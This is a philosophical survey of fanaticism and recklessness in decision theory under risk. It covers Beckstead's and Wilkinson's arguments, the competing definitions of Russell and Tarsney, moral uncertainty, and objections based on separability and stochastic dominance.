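- **Reckless:** For any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is a finite payoff y such that a chance p of getting y is better than getting x for certain.

Recklessness is another name for finite-value fanaticism. A theory must be timid, be reckless or give up transitivity. To see why, suppose a theory is not timid, and that a 0.1% drop in probability counts as slight. Start with any payoff x for certain. Some larger payoff with probability 0.999 is better, some still larger payoff with probability 0.999² is better again, and so on. About 27,600 steps bring the probability down to one in a trillion, and more steps will bring it as low as you like. If the theory keeps transitivity, the last prospect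 is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

This argument doesn't assume expected value theory, so rejecting that theory is not enough to avoid the problem. One could object that extra years of life eventually become boring and lose their value. Beckstead doubts this, and he replies that the same problem arises for any good if more of it is better and a lot more is a lot better, such as how long human civilization flourishes.

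### God's Shop

Beckstead reserves the word "fanaticism" for infinite goods, and he explains the difference with a shop run by God, where every product works exactly as described. You have $20, which is enough for one of these:

- A million more years of life, with a 1% failure rate.
- 1,000,000___ more years of life, with a 50% failure rate. The label has faded, so you can't tell how many more zeros there are.
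- A chance to live forever, which works in one out of 1,000,000,000,___ cases. This label has faded too.

A timid customer may think that a million years is already close to the best life possible, and will buy the first product without asking about the others. A reckless customer will want to know how many zeros are missing from the second label. If every year counts equally and the customer follows expected value theory, the first product is worth 990,000 years, while the second is worth 500,000 if no zeros are missing and five million if one is. A fanatic will buy the chance to live forever, regardless of what is on the other two labels.

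You can talk a reckless person out of any particular long shot with a finite payoff by showing that it is unlikely enough, but a fanatic will give up one with an infinite payoff only if you show that its probability is exactly zero.

### From recklessness to fanaticism

Although the two attitudes are different, Beckstead proves that one leads to the other. His proof assumes transitivity, a preference for infinite goods over finite ones, and what he calls the sure-thing principle, under which one prospect is better than another if it could turn out better and could not turn out worse. For example, winning $5 if a die lands on an even number is better than winning $5 only if it lands on six.

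Suppose you are reckless about years of happy life. Take any finite number of years, n, and any positive probability, p.

1. Because you are reckless, there is some finite number of years, k, such that a chance p of living k years is better than living n years for certain.
2. Living forever is better than living k years.
3. Now compare a chance p of living forever with a chance p of living k years, where both pay off in the same circumstances and you die at once otherwise. The chance of living forever could turn out better and could not turn out worse, so by the sure-thing principle it is better.
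4. By transitivity, a chance p of living forever is better than living n years for certain.

Since n and p could be any numbers, any chance of living forever is better than any finite life. For instance, you would give up a guaranteed million years of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of immortality.

The proof never multiplies a probability by ∞, so Hájek's objection to Pascal's arithmetic doesn't apply to it. The sure-thing principle implies that going to heaven for certain is better than a one-in-a-million chance of it, which rules out treating the coin toss as equal to wagering outright. But the proof doesn't work in reverse. Someone could put an upper limit on the value of finite lives and still think eternal life infinitely better than any of them, which would make them a fanatic about infinite goods but not reckless about finite ones.

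A reckless person could avoid the practical consequences by assigning probability zero to every infinite outcome. Beckstead replies that anyone that certain should accept a bet that pays a penny if they are right and costs them their life savings if they are wrong. He doubts that many people would take it. He also doesn't think we can set infinite cases aside just because they are puzzles for everyone, since physicists already use theories with infinite domains and the universe may well be infinite.

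Like Bostrom, Beckstead thinks that fanatics might behave fairly normally today, because helping future generations to flourish is probably also the best way to bring about infinite goods. He compares this with someone in 1500 who reads a story about telephones and wants people to have them one day. That person would do better to become a teacher than to design a telephone. But helping future generations might no longer be the best way if our descendants reached the limits of technology and became almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but if they were fanatics they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for infinite value, even as their hopes shrank towards zero.

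### Costs on both sides

Timid theories avoid this, but they have problems of their own beyond turning down one of the devil's trades. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is close to the upper limit of value, and consider two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Gamble B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

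A theory with such a limit can rank A above B, because the extra years are worth less than one second of misery. Timid theories with a lower limit on how bad things can get also recommend wild risks with suffering. Beckstead describes a coin toss in which heads means that ten trillion people suffer for a year and tails means that one person has an enjoyable day. If the suffering of ten trillion people is close to the lower limit, the theory recommends raising the number of sufferers on heads to 10⁸⁰ in exchange for one more enjoyable day on tails.

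An upper limit on value also makes our choices depend on places we can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under such a limit, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

Timid theories don't even avoid all long shots. In another of their cases, the people of a utopia believe the past was as good as the present, but historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide terrible crimes. One policy benefits everyone alive if the records are accurate. Another gives similar benefits to a few people, and only if the conspiracy happened. On a timid theory, if the records are accurate, the world is already close to the upper limit of value and nothing can improve it much, so the theory may favour the second policy.

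Before he considered infinite goods, Beckstead thought recklessness seemed less problematic than the alternatives. His later paper with Thomas raises a problem for recklessness that involves only finite payoffs. If you are reckless, you can build a gamble like the St. Petersburg game by choosing each prize so that its small chance of being won is better than having the previous prize for certain. Using transitivity and a weak dominance principle, Beckstead and Thomas show that the whole gamble is then better than every prize it could pay, so whatever you won, you would rather give it back and play again. Earlier writers had found this oddity in expected utility theory with unbounded utility, but Beckstead and Thomas derive it without assuming that theory.

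### Why Beckstead's own argument was at risk

In his thesis, Beckstead argues that what matters most is how well our descendants do over the next millions, billions or trillions of years. He relies on a principle he calls Period Independence, which says that a good period of history adds the same value however many other good periods there are. This implies that the future could be good without limit. Together with expected utility theory, this makes his view reckless and therefore fanatical. The finite value of future generations, which was supposed to show why the far future matters so much, would count for nothing compared with any chance of infinite value.

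He could put an upper limit on value instead, but a low one would reduce the importance of a long future. In an infinite universe, the total value might already be so close to the limit that nothing we did would matter much. He also admits that trying to prevent human extinction can look like buying the devil's last ticket.

Being unsure which moral theory is true doesn't help. Suppose every theory you take seriously ranks prospects by expected utility and you do too, and you prefer any option that some of these theories favour and none opposes. Beckstead adapts a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that your utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

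u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

All the weights are positive, so if one of these functions is unbounded, yours will be too, unless another happens to cancel it. Any credence in a reckless theory therefore makes you reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that you could avoid this by following the theory you find most likely, and they accept that the result might count against using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty.

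Beckstead says he has no solution, and the later paper doesn't offer one either. He doesn't want to give up transitivity, but he thinks the paradox makes it reasonable to take that option more seriously. For practical purposes, he recommends using inconsistent principles "tastefully". He would follow his original view when only finite goods are at stake, and assume that whatever is best for the far future is also best for infinite value. If that assumption fails and we have to weigh the infinite against the finite, he would switch to a timid theory.

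He defends this by pointing out that physicists used Niels Bohr's model of the atom for more than a decade although they knew it was inconsistent, and that mathematicians kept using set theory after they found contradictions in it. But physicists could learn where the model was reliable by checking its predictions against experiments. Moral philosophy, as Beckstead says, has few such external checks. That makes it hard to tell whether someone is using inconsistent principles tastefully or just picking the one that gives the answer they want.

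## What "fanaticism" means now, and how the definitions differ

Beckstead reserved the word "fanaticism" for infinite goods, but most philosophers now use it for the claim about finite goods that he called recklessness. They follow Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (*Ethics*, 2022).

The paper opens with a choice between two charities. You have $2,000 to give away. The first charity will spend it on bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers could run blissful minds forever. There is a tiny chance that your $2,000 will bring infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Wilkinson calls this choice Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first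 proposed computing with positronium.

Expected value theory favours the research however small that chance is, even if it is one in 10¹⁰⁰. It would still favour the research if the bednets saved a billion people. So far this is Pascal's wager with charities in place of religion, but the definition that Wilkinson goes on to give doesn't mention infinite goods:

**Fanaticism** is the claim that, for any probability ε > 0, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain, whichever scale represents these values.

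In the charity case, v is one life saved and ε might be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Fanaticism then implies that the research is better if it could create a large enough finite number of lives. Under expected value theory, any number above 10¹⁰⁰ is enough.

Wilkinson returns to the infinite case with a principle called stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Fanaticism then implies, by essentially the same steps as in Beckstead's proof, that funding the research is better than buying the bednets. So anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and transitivity but would buy the bednets must reject fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense.

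In the finite definition, the prize's value, V, may depend on its probability, ε, so a smaller probability may require a larger prize, whereas a single infinite good is large enough at every ε.

The clause about scales is needed because Wilkinson assumes that value is measured like temperature, with an arbitrary zero. The outcome that scores 0 could be an empty world, a world with billions of happy people or a world full of suffering, and fanaticism has to hold for all of them. Suppose a theory first minimizes expected net suffering and uses expected value only to break ties. If no possible outcome is worse than an empty world, this theory accepts every long shot with a large enough prize. But suppose the world will score −100 unless you either raise it to −99 for certain or take a one-in-a-thousand chance of making it as good as you like. Expected net suffering is 99 with the sure improvement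 and 99.9 with the gamble, so the theory rejects the gamble whatever the prize. The theory is therefore fanatical if an empty world always scores 0, but not on Wilkinson's full definition.

In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson leaves this clause out of the definition. He observes in a note that the clause makes fanaticism a very strong principle, which J. Evershed calls "Super Fanaticism".

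### How the word changed its meaning

Most of the evidence for the change in meaning is in footnotes. Wilkinson traces the term to Bostrom and Beckstead, and says his own version is slightly stronger than theirs and can be used even if infinite value is impossible. Beckstead and Thomas say in a note that Wilkinson's fanaticism is nearly the same as their recklessness. They keep "recklessness", the older word, because people have used "fanaticism" for several related conditions, and they call a preference for any chance of an infinite good "infinity obsession". Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defines fanaticism in the finite sense and warns in a note that Bostrom meant something else.

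The finite sense also appears in introductory writing. Kosonen's 2025 essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* begins with tiny probabilities of great value and surveys the philosophical arguments developed around the finite definition.

Philosophers who use the finite sense also disagree about its details. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes a woman named Kayla who has a slight cough and skips her mother's birthday, because there is a small chance that she has COVID-19 and would infect her grandfather. Kayla gives up something good to avoid a small chance of harm, whereas Bostrom's and Wilkinson's cases involve a small chance of benefit. Russell therefore adds negative fanaticism: for any finite loss and any positive probability, there is some greater finite loss such that suffering the smaller loss for certain is better than risking the greater one at that probability. Russell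 finds it natural to accept both claims or neither, but neither claim entails the other. If value had an upper limit but no lower one, expected value theory would be fanatical about disasters but not about benefits.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) also covers good and bad outcomes, but defines fanaticism as a claim about what rationality requires you to prefer, while the other definitions are about which prospect is better. Kowalczyk points out that saying one prospect is better leaves open what anyone ought to do, so someone could agree that funding positronium research is better than buying bednets but deny that donors have a duty to fund it.

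| | Term | Claim | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Fanaticism | Any chance of an infinite good is better than any finite good | A consequence of the extended decision rule |
| Beckstead | Fanaticism | The same | Uses "recklessness" for the finite claim |
| Wilkinson | Fanaticism | For any finite good and any positive probability, some finite good at that probability is better than the first for certain | Must hold on every scale |
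| Beckstead and Thomas | Recklessness | Nearly the same as Wilkinson's | Applies to one type of good, measured from a fixed baseline |
| Russell | Positive and negative fanaticism | The finite claim, and its counterpart for losses | Either half can hold without the other |
| Tarsney | Narrow fanaticism | Rationality requires preferences of both kinds | Any outcome can serve as the baseline, and outcomes need not be finite |

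### Theories that are fanatical in only one sense

Neither of the two main senses implies the other without further assumptions. Take a theory that first compares prospects by their chance of an infinite good and chooses the higher chance. If the chances are equal, it compares the expected utility of the finite outcomes, where a finite good of size x has the utility

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/1000)

This theory ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite good above any finite good, so it is fanatical in Bostrom's sense. But u(x) never reaches 1, so a 1% chance of any finite good has an expected utility below 0.01. A sure good of 11 has a utility slightly above 0.01, so no finite prize is large enough to make the 1% chance better.

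Expected value theory with no upper limit on value, applied only to finite outcomes, is fanatical in Wilkinson's sense, since a large enough V makes ε × V greater than v. But it doesn't rank prospects with infinite goods, so it doesn't imply that a chance of an infinite good is better than a finite good. That conclusion also requires the assumptions of Beckstead's proof, so Wilkinson's definition is stronger than Bostrom's only if you grant them.

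### When the long shot is a moral theory

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty use the word in a related sense, in which the unlikely thing is the truth of a moral theory. In *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism*, Ross (2006) argues that when we decide whether to act on an ethical theory, we should consider both its probability and its disparity, which is the difference, according to the theory, between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. The paper also discusses fanaticism, and was published five years before Bostrom's "Infinite Ethics" reached its final form.

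*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) roughly defines a fanatical decision theory as one that requires improbable possibilities to dominate our decisions. It examines the view that we should treat moral uncertainty as expected value theory treats ordinary uncertainty. Suppose you are 99% confident in a moral theory on which 10 units of value are at stake in your choice, and 1% confident in one on which 10,000 units are at stake. If the units are comparable, the weighted stakes are 9.9 and 100, so on this view the theory you think is almost certainly false determines what you should do.

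This definition is looser than Wilkinson's or Bostrom's, because domination is a matter of degree and can occur even if no theory allows more than 10,000 units of value. You could then escape the second theory's influence by lowering your confidence in it to one in a million. The problem takes its finite or infinite form only if you have some confidence in a theory on which value is unbounded or infinite.

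### What it takes to deny fanaticism

Since the finite definition covers every probability and every finite good, a single exception is enough to refute fanaticism. You deny fanaticism if you think that, for some ε and some v, a chance ε of V is not better than v for certain, however large V is. You can still accept many long shots. The theory with the utility function u(x) is not fanatical, because it doesn't rank a 1% chance of any finite good, however large, above a sure good of 1,000. But it does rank a 1% chance of 1,000 above a sure good of 5.

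A long shot that isn't better than a sure good isn't necessarily worse. Tarsney uses "anti-fanaticism" for the stronger view that rationality requires you, for some good and some probability, to prefer the good for certain to any prize at that probability or less. Permissivism, which lies between fanaticism and anti-fanaticism, holds that rationality requires neither kind of preference. One version permits both. Another permits, or even requires, you to have no preference between the sure good and the long shot, without being indifferent between them.

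Tarsney recommends the middle position because of a problem with anti-fanaticism. Real choices are rarely between a sure thing and a single long shot. If you stay at home on election day, your candidate might still win, and voting only very slightly raises an already substantial chance of winning. An anti-fanatic who wants to resist long-shot reasoning in practice should therefore prefer some improvement that is certain whatever else happens to any sufficiently small shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

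This leads to a cycle. Suppose the improvement is one extra day of happy life and the small shift is a probability of 1/1000. A lottery with 1,000 equally likely tickets currently gives you 1,001 extra days whichever ticket comes up. You can add a day to every ticket if you accept a shift of 1/1000 towards a worse outcome:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Tickets 3 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,001 days | 1,001 days | 1,001 days |
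| After one trade | 1 day | 1,002 days | 1,002 days |
| After two trades | 2 days | 2 days | 1,003 days |
| After 1,000 trades | 1,000 days | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |

The anti-fanatic prefers each new lottery to the one before, but ends up with 1,000 days for certain instead of 1,001. The proof assumes only that for every outcome there is a better one, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences should not form a cycle.

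The result rules out only this general form of anti-fanaticism. Bounded expected utility can still reject a long shot in favour of a sure thing, but Tarsney shows that it sometimes gives great weight to a slight change in a substantial probability. Someone with incomplete preferences can do better. They can accept trades for as long as they like, and if they treat each choice as settling a preference, they will stop before the last trade leaves them worse off than when they began. Tarsney admits that the only reason he has given to choose this position over fanaticism is that fanaticism is so counterintuitive.

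### Arguments that don't assume expected value theory

The finite definition changed the debate because a philosopher can defend it without assuming expected value theory or the possibility of infinite value. Kowalczyk does this for rescues. A volcano threatens n people on a small island and m people on a larger one, and you have a single boat. You can certainly reach the small island, but you have only a probability p of reaching the large one. Suppose first that you don't know who is where, and that each person is equally likely to be in any position. Each person's chance of survival is then

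Small island: n/(n + m)

Large island: p × m/(n + m)

If pm is greater than n, heading for the large island is better because it gives everyone a better chance of being saved. For instance, if the small island has one person and the chance of reaching the large one is one in a million, the large island must have more than a million inhabitants for this to hold. Kowalczyk then argues that it shouldn't matter who is saved, so heading for the large island is still better once you know who is on each island.

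Nobody has to weigh a bigger benefit against a smaller chance of getting it, so the argument may persuade people who think individuals can ignore tiny probabilities. The last step is the most disputable, because once you know who is on which island, heading for the large island no longer improves everyone's chances. It takes a guaranteed rescue away from the people on the small island.

Wilkinson's best-known argument has a wider scope. It adapts an old objection to the view that the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that people who deny fanaticism have a similar problem. Imagine two policies that would save these numbers of lives:

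| | Probability 0.9 | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy Y | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

X is clearly better. Now suppose that, only in the first column, ancient Egypt contained value equal to another 1,000 lives. Neither policy affects this. If we count the whole history of the world, X gives a 90% chance of 1,001,000 and Y gives a 90.1% chance of 1,000. If Egypt is irrelevant, X must still be better, which means accepting a slightly lower probability for a much larger payoff. This is one of the devil's trades, and accepting enough of them leads to fanaticism. So anyone who denies fanaticism but keeps transitivity must at some point let what happened in ancient Egypt change the ranking of the policies.

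The argument depends on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. Russell objects that separability contradicts stochastic dominance, using a result that Zachary Goodsell had applied to population ethics. In Wilkinson's presentation of the objection, you toss a coin. Option H lets you play a St. Petersburg game if it lands heads and gives you nothing if it lands tails, while option T does the reverse. They are equally good. Now let the background be a second copy of H, with the same coin and the same winnings. H with this background pays double on heads and nothing on tails, whereas T with this background pays for one game either way:

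| | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/4 | Probability 1/8 | Probability 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H plus background | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| T plus background | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The columns match equal probabilities, not the same coin tosses. The pattern continues to the right, so T plus background is better by stochastic dominance. Adding the same background to both options has broken a tie between them, so separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true, and any argument that needs both is unsound.

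Wilkinson replies by restricting separability to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options. This excludes Russell's case, since H is not independent of a copy of itself, but still covers ancient Egypt, which has nothing to do with how our policies turn out. The restriction also excludes the table of policies above, so Wilkinson returns to an argument from his 2022 paper. Suppose you are so unsure how much value the past contained that extremely high and extremely low totals are both fairly likely. Getting v for certain helps the world reach a given total only if the past falls short of it by no more than v. A chance ε of a huge V can help whenever the shortfall is no more than V. If your uncertainty is spread widely enough, the chance of V makes the world more likely to reach any given total, so it is better by stochastic dominance. Restricted separability then implies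 that it is also better without the background.

The restriction needs a justification that doesn't also support full separability. In 2022 Wilkinson argued that you could spend years studying the ancient Indus Valley and know in advance that, whatever you found, you would judge the long shot no better than the sure thing, and that it would be irrational to rank the long shot higher before doing the research. Russell answers that the general principle behind this argument, combined with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. Suppose you can play either of two independent St. Petersburg games, and the second pays slightly more. Any amount the second game pays will be finite, so once you knew the amount, you would not prefer it to playing the first. Yet the second game is better before either is played.

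In the later paper, Wilkinson therefore relies on a narrower principle. It applies only if every possible discovery would leave you comparing the same two options, with the same amount added to all their outcomes. The principle therefore applies to research on the past but not to Russell's pair of games. The restriction is reasonable because adding a constant doesn't change the differences between outcomes.

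The repaired argument, however, proves much more than fanaticism. Whenever one option has a higher expected value than another, some independent background makes the first stochastically dominate the second. As Wilkinson acknowledges, restricted separability and stochastic dominance together imply almost every verdict of expected value theory, including in everyday gambles with moderate probabilities. Someone who rejects expected value theory because they think a little caution about risk is reasonable already has to reject one of his premises.
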